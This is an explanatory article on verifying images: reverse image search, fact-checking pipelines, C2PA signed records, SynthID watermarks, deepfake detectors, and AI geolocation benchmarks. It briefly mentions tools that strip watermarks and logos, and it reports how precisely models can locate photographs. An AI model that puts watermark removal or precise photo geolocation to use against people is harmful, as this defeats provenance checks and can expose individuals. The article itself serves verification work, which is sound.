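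Xiao and colleagues conclude that searching with the image works best for out-of-context pictures, but their accuracy figures don't show this. Searching for the caption scored 85.4% and searching with the image scored 83.3%. These percentages fit a group of 48 posts, so the difference is a single post. The conclusion rests on their own reading of the results, in which image searches led to pages that contained the actual picture and caption searches led to loosely related ones. It is plausible, but the evidence is thin. It makes sense to run both searches, as they did in their later experiments, because a caption search tests whether the event happened and an image search tests whether the picture belongs to it.

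An earlier copy does not always mean deception. Some of the genuine posts in the set came from reputable news outlets that had illustrated a story with a picture of an unrelated event. GPT-4o flagged some of these as fake when it reasoned in several steps, and Xiao and colleagues regard this strictness as useful. Whether an earlier copy disproves a model's answer depends on what the answer claims. If the picture is from last year, "this is a photograph of yesterday's flood" is false, but "this article is about yesterday's flood" may still be true.

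Videos are a partial exception. In *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ways to find the original sources of manipulated videos. Running 16 frames from each video through Google Lens, with up to ten results per frame, found the source for 26% of the videos. Models that wrote YouTube queries and revised them after each failure found it for 23% to 60%, although they could examine at most six videos each time. GPT-5.5 did best. Search engines index thumbnails and cover images but seldom a video's other frames, whereas text searches can match the names and events in video titles.

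Verifiers handle this problem by searching with the thumbnails that YouTube creates. First Draft's *Verification as a process* gives the example of a video of the 2011 Minsk subway bombing that circulated again during the 2016 Brussels attacks. If a picture might be a still from a video, a checker should search with both the picture and words.

### An automated version

Ullrich and Drchal (2026), in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC*, describe a fact-checking system that is simple enough to follow from start to finish. They built it at the Czech Technical University in Prague for a contest on claims that combine text with images, in which it came third. It works like this:

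1. The software sends each image in the claim to Google Lens through Serper, a company that sells search results to programs. It gets back up to 30 results, each with a web address and a thumbnail of the matching image.
2. Firecrawl, a scraping service, downloads each page and converts it to plain text. The software drops any page that comes back empty.
3. A program called Htmldate estimates when each page appeared, and the software discards pages newer than the claim.
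4. The software keeps the first nine of the pages that remain.
5. GPT-5.1 receives the claim, its images and the text of those pages, with a note that each text appeared next to a similar image. It also receives up to seven passages from a separate search for the claim's wording.
6. GPT-5.1 writes up to ten questions about the claim, answers them with a numbered source for each answer, and chooses a verdict. The options are supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough evidence.

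In the contest, the date filter stopped the system from copying a fact check that appeared after the claim. A real user would want to see that fact check. To test a model's answer, a developer could keep all the pages and compare their dates with the date the model gives for the photograph.

Dates that are close together need careful comparison. First Draft reports that in 2013 the broadcaster RT questioned videos of the chemical attack on Ghouta, in Syria, because they seemed to predate it. The bombs fell at 02:30 on 21 August, but YouTube dated the uploads 20 August because it used Pacific time, ten hours behind Syria. Software that compares dates in whole days should therefore ignore gaps of a day or so.

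Ullrich and Drchal left the thumbnails out of GPT-5.1's input so that the model would not confuse them with the images in the claim. The system therefore relies on Lens to match pictures, and a lookalike can bring in a page about some other event. Comparing each thumbnail with the query image by hash or embedding would take little extra computation and would remove many of the lookalikes.

Checking a claim with one image costs about seven cents, or under two cents with a free scraper, which Ullrich and Drchal recommend. Each search costs $0.003, and scraping costs $0.006 a page, or about $0.05 for an image with nine usable pages. GPT-5.1 costs $0.013 a claim on average at OpenAI's batch rates, for about 11,000 tokens (word fragments) of input and 1,150 of output. The scraping estimate may be too low, because it counts only the nine usable pages and the software seems to scrape every result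 before it filters. Scraping 30 pages would cost $0.18.

Ullrich and Drchal did not run the system without image search, so how much the search contributed is unknown, but an experiment by Tonglet and colleagues gives a better idea. GPT-4 named the exact date of a photograph 0.17% of the time from the picture alone and 7.58% of the time from the text of pages found by an image search. The improvement is large, but accuracy was still poor, and even when the researchers asked only for the right year, the best score was 19.78%.

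The AIC CTU system makes one request per image, whereas a person who gets poor results would try again with a crop or another engine. *ToolSmith* (2026), a framework for search agents, automates some of these retries. A model ranks the matches, and if none is useful, it has to explain why and suggest a next step, such as cropping the image or switching to a text search. However, each retry takes time and costs money. The system in *NoteVQA* (2026), which also reaches Google Lens through Serper, gets only one reverse image search per task because the searches are expensive and easily disrupted.

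### Why a search misses copies that exist

Tonglet and colleagues found matching pages for 66.2% of the 5Pils test images that had known earlier copies, which is the recall of their search. They used only Google's engine and counted a success only if it returned a page that had a full or partial match and that their scraper could read.

The figure is probably too high for photographs in general, since it covers only pictures that fact-checkers had already managed to trace. Some of the successes may also be useless, because any page published before the fact check counted, even one that repeated the false caption. Other features of the test lowered the figure. The researchers excluded articles by other fact-checkers, which a live search would return, and they used only one search engine, where a person would have tried more.

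Many failures happen after the search has worked. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the contest that AIC CTU entered. Google's image search found 9,717 pages for the test claims, and the organisers' software extracted text from 7,814 of them (about 80%). Some of that text was only menus, footers and cookie notices. One team scraped the pages again with an automated browser and got 15.7% more text about the images.

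Much of the trouble comes from social media sites such as Facebook and Instagram, which block scrapers, so the AIC CTU system discarded results from them. A person can log in and read a post there, which may be the only place where the photographer explained the picture.

Sometimes the search engine returns nothing. Ullrich and Drchal noticed that Lens often gave no results for claims from as recently as 2022, or for images with graphic content. These gaps matter because people who miscaption pictures often reuse old ones, and photographs of war are often graphic. A model's content filter can also leave the checker without an answer later in the process. In a sample of 100 images that Tonglet and colleagues examined by hand, GPT-4's filter blocked 13.7% of the answers.

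Cao and colleagues conclude that using several engines is "crucial". Adding an engine can turn up more pages, but the contest is weak evidence for how much it helps. Cao and colleagues credit the AIC CTU team with combining Google Lens with the image search that the organisers had already run. But in the team's own paper, Ullrich and Drchal say they used Lens alone and dropped the organisers' image collections because the entries had no web addresses.

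### What an empty result is worth

GPT-5 said a genuine Reuters photograph from Gaza was AI-generated, partly because its search had found no copy of it. A short calculation shows that an empty search result is weak evidence.

If 10% of 1,000 pictures have never appeared online, a search will find nothing for those 100. With a recall of 66%, it will also find nothing for 306 of the other 900. Only 100 of these 406 empty results, or about 25%, come from pictures that have never been online. An empty result therefore raises that probability from 10% to about 25%, but the picture has still probably been online before. Raising the probability to 90% would require a recall of nearly 99%.

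A second engine with the same recall would help if it missed different pictures. If its failures were independent of the first engine's, both engines would miss about 104 of the 900, and the probability would rise to 49%. Real engines will do worse because they miss some of the same pictures. Jhaveri notes that they search only websites open to indexing.

A newsroom that wants to publish an image may make the opposite mistake and treat a search with no matches as permission to use it. Claire Wardle, who taught the five pillars to journalists, warned in First Draft's guide that finding no matches "doesn't mean 'amazing, we can use it'" and that the other checks must continue.

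Software should also record why it found nothing. A search that runs normally and returns no matches gives a little information, while one that fails with an error gives none. If the search returns matches but the scraper can't open their pages, earlier copies may well exist. If a program reports all three cases as "no match", the model that reads its output can't tell them apart.

### False captions on the matching pages

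An earlier copy shows that the picture was on a certain page by a certain date, but that page's caption may still be false. For *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025), Full Fact reporters used Google Lens to search with stills from misleading videos they had already checked, and read the AI-written summaries above the results. For at least ten videos, the summary did not identify fake footage as fake or contained some other false claim. In four cases it repeated the false caption from social media. One summary mislabelled a crowd on a beach, apparently in Goa, as people on Dover Beach in England. Another mislabelled a plane taking off from Heathrow in May 2024 as the Air India jet that crashed in Ahmedabad in June 2025.

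Google blamed the search results rather than the summaries, saying that the visual matches came from pages and posts with false information, which the summaries then drew on. That would mean that the image search found matching images but the answer was still wrong. False captions are unlikely to explain every case, though. Full Fact searched for two frames taken moments apart in the same video game clip, and one summary described a gun that shoots down rockets while the other described a SpaceX launch.

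Full Fact does not say how many searches it ran, so its findings don't give an error rate. Shaban (2025), writing for GhanaFact in *AI hallucination*, also reported false and misleading Lens summaries. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* describes a later case in which a summary called a fake image of an attack on a British train a "still from a BBC news report" and linked to a real BBC article about the attack.

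Irrelevant pages may do more harm than false ones. In the sample that Tonglet and colleagues examined by hand, 17.9% of GPT-4's answers were wrong because they relied on irrelevant evidence, and only 1.8% contained misinformation. Yu and colleagues give the example of a first-aid video in which someone had replaced three instructors' faces. After six rounds of searching, a system had found the original video and identified all three swaps. With two more rounds, it also found another organisation's first-aid video, started listing differences between the two courses, and identified only one swap.

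In the *XFACTA* tests, filtering out unreliable websites raised GPT-4o's accuracy with image search slightly, from 77.9% to 79.6%, or about four more correct answers out of 240 posts. Asking a model to pick out the relevant passages raised accuracy to 81.3%, but required processing far more text.

Neither method deals with copies that look like independent sources. Suppose a page with a given caption is three times as likely to turn up if the caption is true as if it is false. Five pages whose authors each checked the facts separately would multiply the odds in favour of the caption by 3⁵, or 243. If four of the pages were copied from the fifth, all five would multiply the odds by only 3. A program that counts pages would treat both cases the same.

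Copied captions often share wording, including any mistakes, and the pictures tend to have the same crop or added text. Software can use these signs to group the pages, count each group once, and compare the groups by their earliest date and whether they name a photographer. For the cargo-plane picture, every post that repeated the claim about Kabul would fall into one group, with no copy older than August 2021. The Air Force's 2013 page, which credits Ramon Brockington, should outweigh all of them.

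## Metadata, signed records and watermarks

When an image search finds no earlier copy, the file may still contain evidence of where the image came from. Cameras write details of each shot into the file. Some cameras and AI tools also attach a signed record, and some AI tools hide a watermark in the pixels. Software can read all of this quickly, so it is an easy way to check a model's answer about whether a picture is real or AI-generated, but it is much less useful for detecting a false caption.

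### Camera metadata

Exif data usually includes the time of capture, the camera model and the exposure settings, and sometimes the coordinates. Copies from social media rarely retain any of it. Where it survives, anyone can change it with free software, and the file doesn't show who did. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry standards body, designed a signed record partly to fix this. According to C2PA (2025), the record makes it possible to attribute the same details to somebody.

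In 2025 Sam Patterson, a highly ranked player of GeoGuessr (a game of locating Street View scenes), tested whether fake GPS tags in image files would mislead OpenAI's o3 model. He reminded o3 to read the tags. For one picture, o3 replied that the coordinates were in suburban Bangkok, "obviously nowhere near the Andean coffee-zone scene in the photo" (quoted in Willison, *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*). Patterson wrote that o3 still found the real locations (quoted in Slashdot, *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player*).

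Patterson concluded that false Exif data doesn't mislead the model, but his test doesn't support so broad a claim. Bangkok looks nothing like the Andes, but coordinates from the next valley might not contradict anything in the picture. The test does show that it is sensible to treat the tags as one more claim and compare them with the scene.

If the place or date a model gives matches the Exif data, that is weak evidence at most that the model is right. The model may have copied its answer from the tags, which would make the match worthless. A mismatch is a reason to look further, though a camera set to the wrong time zone could cause one. The tags are weak evidence of whether an image is authentic, because a forger can copy a camera's name into a generated picture and a genuine photograph may have no tags left. Software should read the tags directly, because models sometimes invent metadata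 readings.

### How a signed record works

Content Credentials use cryptography to tie a record to one particular file. The steps here come from version 2.2 of the technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, which dates from May 2025. (Version 2.3 is C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026).) A camera that supports the standard does roughly the following when someone takes a photograph:

1. It computes a cryptographic hash of the picture, so that any later change will show.
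2. It writes a set of statements, called assertions. Every record must include the hash and a list of actions such as "created" or "edited". A camera would usually add details about itself and a thumbnail.
3. It lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds.
4. It embeds the assertions, claim and signature in the image file, with a certificate that identifies the signer. If the camera is online, it can also get a time-stamp from an independent authority, confirming that the file existed at that moment.

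To check the file, a program called a validator uses the public key in the certificate to test the signature. It also checks that the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list and that nobody has revoked it. Then it recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the record.

A forger who alters the picture also has to replace the stored hash, and that breaks the signature. They could sign the new version with their own key, which would produce a mathematically valid signature under a different certificate. Software should therefore never accept a valid signature without checking who signed.

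A valid signature proves who signed the record and that the file has not changed since. Everything else in the record is only the signer's claim. C2PA states that Content Credentials do not judge whether the information is true. The signer is often a device or a program, so the record may not identify the photographer. A camera would also sign a photograph of a fake image on a computer screen.

Editing software that supports the standard adds a new record after each change and keeps the earlier file's record as an "ingredient". For a picture from an AI tool, the ingredients can include the prompt. With a surviving record of this kind, a fact-checker could have traced the altered picture of Elon Musk balancing silverware directly to the genuine photograph.

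The validator's result needs careful translation before it can count for or against a model's answer:

| Validator's result | What follows for the model's answer |
|---|---|
| Trusted record of a camera capture | Strong support for "real photograph" |
| Trusted record from an AI image tool | "Untouched photograph" is false; the list of actions may show whether the tool made the picture or edited one |
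| Valid signature, signer not on the trust list | No more weight than Exif data |
| Picture does not match the stored hash | The file changed after signing, perhaps only through resizing; no verdict |
| Certificate expired, no time-stamp | No verdict, because expiry is not tampering |
| No record | No conclusion |

The case in the last row will be by far the most common, because most cameras in use don't sign anything and records are easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the causes of loss. The specification allows software to recover a lost record from an online repository by using a fingerprint of the picture or a watermark in it, but only if someone stored the record there.

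### A signed photograph with a false caption

Suppose Ramon Brockington had taken his picture of typhoon survivors in a cargo plane with a signing camera (none existed in 2013), and somebody posted the original file in August 2021 as an Indian Air Force flight out of Kabul. A validator would report a trusted signature, an unchanged file and a time-stamp of 17 November 2013. It would report the same if the caption were true, because the post's text is not in the file.

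The record would still help check parts of the caption. The time-stamp rules out August 2021, since the file already existed eight years earlier. Coordinates in the record would count strongly against Kabul, although C2PA encourages developers to let photographers leave such details out. The record would not show whose air force it was. The caption "Indian Air Force evacuates typhoon survivors, November 2013" would also be false, but it would be consistent with the whole record.

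A program that treated a valid signature as confirmation of the caption would approve that second caption. A model can make the same mistake by calling a picture "verified" without specifying what was verified. OpenAI warns on its help page that these signals do not guarantee that content is "presented in the correct context". A checker should use the signature to assess the claim of authenticity, the time-stamp to assess the date, and other evidence to assess the people and the event.

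The time-stamp can only refute a caption about an event that happened after the time-stamp. The specification lets a signer add one later, so a time-stamp from 2026 does not show that the photograph dates from 2026.

Dufour and colleagues found that people who miscaption pictures often put the false words on the image itself. This would change the pixels, so the hash would no longer match and a validator would report a changed file. But it would report the same thing if a newspaper had added its logo.

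### How a watermark gets into a picture and out again

A watermark is part of the pixels, so it can survive a screenshot that destroys a signed record. The best-documented system is Google DeepMind's SynthID. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe a pair of neural networks. The encoder takes a finished picture and returns a copy with changes too small to see. The decoder takes any picture and computes a score for whether the mark is present. The training goal for the pair is

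$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),+1)+\ell(g(\tau(x)),-1)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\epsilon$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $f$ the encoder, $g$ the decoder, $\tau$ a random everyday alteration such as compression or cropping, and $\ell$ a penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalises marks that the decoder misses after the alteration, and the second penalises false alarms on unmarked pictures. The condition on $d$, a measure of visible difference, keeps the mark from showing. Relaxing it would allow a stronger mark, which would survive more damage but might spoil the picture.

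After training, the developers choose the score at which the decoder reports a watermark. They set it so that only a tiny share of unmarked pictures, such as one in 1,000, would exceed it. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in DeepMind's own tests at that setting, a version of SynthID for outside partners detected 99.72% of watermarked pictures under worst-case alterations. The next best method detected 83.37%.

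These figures apply only to pictures that went through the encoder. The decoder is trained to detect one hidden pattern, so it can't distinguish a generated picture without that pattern from an unmarked photograph. A watermark detector therefore usually recognises only its own maker's images. Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone on 6 October 2026, with a notice on the front page that "This is not a general AI detector."

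### Which companies mark their images

Several companies now share Google's watermark, so its detector covers more than Google's own images. Gowal and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Google was marking all of its AI-generated images. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* also lists OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao as users of the watermark, with Apple to follow soon.

OpenAI began attaching Content Credentials to images in 2024 and added SynthID in May 2026. According to its help page, supported images from ChatGPT, Codex (its coding agent) and its API have both. Anthropic says that Claude models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026 attach Content Credentials to generated files where the format supports them. PhotoWorkout's *Anthropic Now Watermarks Claude’s Text and Signs Its Images* (2026) lists PNG, JPG and SVG, and says the marking applies worldwide. Amazon has signed images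 from its Titan Image Generator by default since September 2024, according to AWS's *Announcing Content Credentials for Amazon Titan Image Generator* (2024).

9to5Google reports that Google's Pixel 10 phones attach Content Credentials to every photo taken with the built-in camera app. PhotoWorkout says Canon, Sony, Nikon and Leica have shipped cameras that sign photos or committed to doing so. A signed record can therefore accompany either a camera photo or an AI-generated image, and software that checks only whether a record exists cannot tell them apart.

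Coverage may grow, since the EU's duty to mark AI output in machine-readable form became enforceable on 2 December 2026, according to PhotoWorkout. It will probably never be complete, because SynthID is a separate step after generation, and somebody running a downloadable model on their own computer can skip such a step. EBU Spotlight, a guide for verifiers, notes that people have also made tools that they say remove SynthID.

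Since August 2026, Google has let users turn off the visible logo in the corner of a generated picture, though the hidden SynthID mark remains (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). So a missing logo is no evidence that a picture is real.

### What to conclude from a watermark, or from none

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 pictures are AI-generated and that half of those come from tools that add SynthID. At the rates DeepMind measured, the detector would flag about 150 marked pictures and one unmarked one, so more than 99% of detections would be right. But about 150 of the remaining 850 pictures would also be AI-generated, so a picture that wasn't flagged would still have about an 18% chance of being AI-generated, down from 30%. Even a perfect detector would barely change that, because half of the AI-generated pictures never had a mark.

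If a model calls a picture an untouched photograph and the detector finds a watermark, the model is almost certainly wrong. But the watermark shows only that an AI tool generated or edited the picture, and for still images Google's detector does not show which. For example, it could not have settled whether Google's tools had made the whole picture of Trump, Ken Paxton and Grimace or only added Grimace. A genuine news photograph could also get a watermark if someone sharpened a copy with an AI tool. If an image search finds an older copy without a watermark at a news agency, the checker should compare the two before calling the scene fake.

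If the detector finds nothing, the checker should make no judgment about authenticity and look for other evidence. OpenAI's own verification tool likewise draws no firm conclusion when it finds no signal. The tool looks for both a signed record and a watermark. Either is enough to show that OpenAI's tools were involved, and one can survive without the other. The sample result in OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, has a trusted signed record but no detected watermark.

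OpenAI offers this check to other companies' software. Rijo reports that the terms of Google's website ban bulk checking by software, so a newsroom can use the website to check a doubtful picture but not thousands of model answers.

### NewsGuard's test of Gemini

A NewsGuard test in January 2026 showed the gap between a maker's own images and other makers' images. In *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) gave Gemini five images from Nano Banana Pro, Google's own generator, after removing the watermarks. These were presumably the visible watermarks, since Google designed SynthID to survive such removal. Gemini recognised all five images as AI-generated.

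They also used a free tool to remove the visible logo from 20 videos made with OpenAI's Sora, then asked Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok two questions about each video, for 40 answers per chatbot. Gemini failed to identify the video as AI-generated in 31 answers, ChatGPT in 37 and Grok in 38. They counted refusals to answer as failures. Google explained that it had announced verification only for content from its own AI.

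Five images are a very small sample. A check that worked only 55% of the time would still get all five right about once in 20 attempts. The comparison is also between still images and videos. But the result fits how watermarks work, and Google's explanation suggests that Gemini did well because it had a detector for those pictures, not because it was better at judging them by their appearance.

A chatbot may not use a detector properly even when one is available. Google's AI Mode described the fabricated picture of Elizaldy Co as real, even though Google's own generator had made it. Chatbots can also misread visible marks. Grok attributed one of the videos that still had its Sora logo to "Sora News", which does not exist. It is safer for software to run the detector directly and compare the result with the model's answer.

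### Adding a deepfake detector

Deepfake detectors are meant to cover pictures that have no mark. Google sells one, the Content Detection API, which according to InfoQ (2026) analyses noise patterns and other artefacts and covers images from other companies' models. Gowal and colleagues consider such detectors generally less reliable than watermarks, though they also build watermarks and so are not neutral. The detectors also sometimes misclassify real photographs as fake.

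Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026) found in *Fact or Fake?* that their fact-checking system did worse when they added a detector's answer ("real" or "fake") and its confidence to the evidence. In their system, one model searches the web and examines the picture with various tools, two more argue for and against the claim, and another gives the verdict.

They used two collections of claims that pair a picture with text. In MMFakeBench, most of the falsehoods are in the words or in how the words fit the picture, while DGM4 includes many swapped and edited faces. The scores are F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of a method's positive answers that are correct:

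$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

| System | MMFakeBench | DGM4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best of five detectors alone | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fact-checking with a detector's answer | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Fact-checking without it | 0.81 | 0.55 |

Accuracy figures make the detectors look better than they are. The detector FatFormer judged 79% of the MMFakeBench claims correctly, compared with 76% for the combined system, but its recall was only 0.53. This recall figure appears to be an average over true and false claims. If so, a detector that gave every item the same answer would score 0.5, and FatFormer's accuracy probably comes mostly from the uneven mix of true and false claims.

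On MMFakeBench, a detector can mislead the system by correctly labeling a genuine photograph "real" when its caption is false, because the models treat the label as support for the caption. On DGM4, detectors also often missed the edits. In one case, a face swap was so smooth that the detector labeled the picture real with high confidence. The system cut short its examination of the image, both debating models cited the detector, and the final verdict was that the claim was true.

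Sagar and colleagues do not name the detector they used in the combined system, but all five were weak on these collections, so a better one might worsen the results less. They also gave the detector's answer to models that were judging the whole claim. A checker that first separated "this is a real photograph" from "this is Kabul in August 2021" could use the score for the first claim only. Nobody has tested whether the detector would then improve the results, but this would at least keep a picture's authenticity from counting as evidence that its caption is true.

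## Checking where a picture was taken

Few photographs come with trustworthy coordinates in the file, so verifiers usually have to work out the location from what the picture shows. They first use general clues to narrow down the region, then find the exact spot and match it against maps and other imagery. Multimodal models have become very good at narrowing down the region but are much less reliable at finding the exact spot, which a verifier needs to confirm a caption that names a street or building.

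### How investigators find the spot

Radu Casapu, one of several expert GeoGuessr players who helped researchers test AI models, worked out where a picture of a road was taken by combining three clues that each fit a large area. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Use GeoGuessr Champion to Test Geolocation Accuracy in VLMs* describes his reasoning. A house with white walls and a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal. The trees looked like eucalyptus, which pointed to northern Portugal or Galicia, in north-west Spain. The signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so he correctly chose Galicia.

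A guess of "Galicia" would score well in the game, but Galicia covers almost 30,000 square kilometres. An investigator would next propose a particular spot, perhaps by searching for a shop name or by following roads on a satellite map until one bends like the road in the picture. They would then compare the picture with satellite and street imagery of that spot.

Investigators match fixed features, such as ridgelines, roofs, pylons and road junctions, rather than things that move, such as cars and awnings. They need several matches, since many places have similar features, such as a white church. Features that usually occur together add little evidence beyond the first. A petrol chain's canopy, sign and pumps look alike at hundreds of sites, so together they count as roughly one match.

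The arrangement of the features also shows where the photographer stood. If a water tower appears directly behind the corner of a school, the camera was somewhere on the line through both on the map. A second pair of aligned objects gives a second line, and the camera was where the two lines cross. The investigator then checks whether everything else would be visible from that point, and looks for anything that doesn't fit.

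Other people can repeat this last step. A reader who knows nothing about Spanish signposts can still open the same satellite view and look for the same roofs. The proposed location can therefore come from any source, even a model that gives coordinates without explaining them, as long as the photo matches the satellite view.

Reference imagery can be false. *OSINT Field Notes #13* (Strick, 2026) describes a Russian military site near St Petersburg that was hidden on Yandex Maps under copied squares of fake trees. Other providers' images showed the buildings and paved areas, so it helps to compare providers. Imagery can also be out of date, so a building may be missing only because the image was taken before it was built or after it was demolished.

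### Guessing from memory and matching against images

A multimodal model without tools works out coordinates from the picture and from what it learned in training. Other systems use a guess like this only to choose candidates, which they then compare with stored images of real places.

*PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of the second kind, built for GeoGuessr. The system divides the world into cells that mostly follow administrative borders and picks the five most likely for a given scene. It then compares the scene's embedding with those of stored Street View locations in those cells and returns the most similar one. In tests on 5,000 locations, adding the comparison raised the share of answers within 1 km (street level) from 1.3% to 4.8%, while the share within 750 km (country level) stayed at about 95%.

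The system could only return one of its 100,000 stored locations. Circles with a 1 km radius around all of them would cover at most 314,000 square kilometres, about the area of Poland, so for many pictures there was no stored location within 1 km.

Geo-Sleuth, an open-source tool, carries out more of the steps an investigator would. Fact-checkers at the Chinese news outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻) tested it in *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026). The tool reads the Exif data and any text in the picture, runs a reverse image search, and lists candidate places. It then estimates where the camera was from the sun's direction, shadows, skyline, roads and map data. Separately, it compares the picture with satellite images, Google Street View and Baidu panoramas. A language model checks only the few highest-ranked candidates. The tool then reports coordinates, an error radius, a confidence rating and supporting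 images.

On ten photographs, Geo-Sleuth's median error was 0.63 km, slightly worse than the free version of ChatGPT's 0.39 km. This is weak evidence against matching, because the two ran on different OpenAI models and the fact-checkers tested each photograph only once. Geo-Sleuth's supporting images are still useful because a person can check them.

AI models have trouble searching a scene for the details needed to match a photo to a place. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models in an offline copy of Street View where they could turn, zoom and move. In 80 of the tasks, a model had to find, read or count something nearby that was out of view at the start. The best models scored 35% on these tasks. Skill at estimating coordinates was a poor predictor of success. GPT-5.4, for example, ranked third on one set of coordinate tasks but tied for 18th at finding things.

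The models that were best at coordinates hardly moved at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher on the championship locations when the researchers took away its ability to move (4,646 points out of 5,000, against 4,352 with it). So a model can return good coordinates without having explored the surroundings, and a checker has to run the match as a separate step. (In *GeoRC*, which compares models with expert players, the models lag behind in explaining their answers.)

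### How accurate the guesses are

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) describes a large test of guessing from memory where photographs were taken. The researchers gave models 6,000 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, with the location tags hidden. They balanced the set across continents and removed images that are impossible to locate, such as extreme close-ups. The models had no access to metadata and could not use image search or other tools.

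| Model | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

The median alone can hide differences between models. Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 have almost the same median, but Kimi K3 found the right area, to within about one square kilometre, much more often. The photographs come from a public collection that the models may have seen in training, but Anthropic found a similar distribution of results with photographs taken after the models' training data ended.

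Anthropic concluded that the best models are approaching superhuman ability at locating outdoor photographs, but nobody asked people to locate these 6,000 pictures. The human figures come from 458 GeoGuessr matches recorded by Haas and colleagues, in which the top 0.01% of players had a median error of 151 km. Those players saw Street View scenes and could look around, which should have made the task easier. But Haas and colleagues also point out that GeoGuessr makes each round of a match harder, which raised their own system's error too. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

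Mao and colleagues make a fairer comparison, because people and models tried to locate the same 42 places, taken from the GeoGuessr World Cup finals of 2023 and 2024. The better of the two finalists' guesses for each place averaged 4,770 points, and no model matched that. The comparison is still rough, because finalists had one minute and a map to click on, while models had up to 40 steps and no map. Counting only the better guess also raises the human score. The researchers did not test the Mythos models or Gemini 4.

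Bellingcat checked Anthropic's claim on 52 photographs that had never been online. Postma and Ramalho (2026) report in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* that several models located at least ten of them to within 1 km, and the best located more than half to within 25 km. Claude Opus, Claude Fable and Gemini 4 Argon did best, but none came close to finding the exact spot every time. Ten out of 52 is 19%, but with so few photographs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 32%.

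GeoSeer, a commercial geolocation service, rejected four photographs as unsuitable, and Mistral Large 4 gave no location for one, citing a lack of information.

#### Bellingcat's earlier rounds

Bellingcat had noticed rapid improvement by April 2025, when its founder, Eliot Higgins, compared the models to an electric whisk, which does the same job as a hand whisk but faster, and said the result still needs checking (quoted in Willison, 2025). In June 2025, Bellingcat ran 500 tests with 25 of its own holiday photographs. OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best, and Google Lens beat most of the other models.

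Two months later the order had changed. Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* ranked Google's AI Mode first and found GPT-5, even in its slower "Thinking" mode, considerably worse than o4-mini-high. One photograph showed a hotel on the beach at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Only AI Mode named the town. Most of the older models named the right country but not the town, and many chose Scheveningen, a resort less than 20 km away that also has a Ferris wheel. GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro chose a beach in France.

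Bellingcat scored the 2025 answers from 0 to 10 for specificity and accuracy, so those scores can't be compared with the distances from 2026. They do show that an update can make a model worse at this task, so a checker that relies on a model's known error has to measure it again for each new version.

### Two ways to score a distance

Many tests convert distances into GeoGuessr points. The company does not publish its rule, but Haas and colleagues reverse-engineered it. For an error of $d$ kilometres on the world map, the score is

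$$S(d)=5000\,e^{-d/1492.7}$$

An error of 0.5 km scores about 4,998 points and an error of 5 km about 4,983, a difference of only 15. Reducing an error from 500 km to 50 km raises the score much more, from about 3,577 to 4,835. This scoring suits a game in which most guesses are far off, but it barely penalizes a 5 km error, which would put an investigator in the wrong part of town.

Postma and Ramalho therefore added a second measure, the Mean Log Score, which runs from 0 to 100 and depends on the logarithm of the distance. Since

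$$\log_{10}5-\log_{10}0.5=\log_{10}500-\log_{10}50=1,$$

going from 5 km to 0.5 km counts for as much as going from 500 km to 50 km.

The choice of measure can change which tool looks best. In the ten-photograph test by 澎湃新闻, GeoSeer and the Chinese chatbot Doubao had the highest point totals. ChatGPT and Geo-Sleuth had much smaller median errors, and each placed six photographs within 1 km of the correct location but missed three by more than 25 km. Someone looking for a specific place to compare with the photograph would want ChatGPT's precision. For catching captions that name the wrong country, a tool that is rarely far off may be better, even if it is seldom exact.

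Point averages also penalise models for declining to answer. In Mao and colleagues' tests, a refusal scores zero and any guess scores more. GPT-5.2 averaged only 1,243 points across the 80 locations the researchers chose themselves, but 4,324 on the ones it answered. These averages imply that it answered about 23 of the 80, presumably the easier ones. A newsroom might still prefer GPT-5.2 to a model that guesses every time.

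### Testing the place in a caption

A model's estimate can help to test a caption, or another model's answer, even when it is not precise enough to identify the street. Software could do it like this:

1. Extract the claimed place and look up its coordinates. For a city or country, use the point inside its borders that is nearest to the estimate.
2. Ask a model for coordinates without showing it the caption, since a place name could sway the estimate. To check a model's answer, use a different model, because the first may repeat its mistake.
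3. Calculate the distance between the two places.
4. Look up how often the estimating model is wrong by at least that much on pictures whose location is known.

The third step uses the haversine formula, which gives the distance over the Earth's surface between two points with latitudes $\phi_1,\phi_2$ and longitudes $\lambda_1,\lambda_2$:

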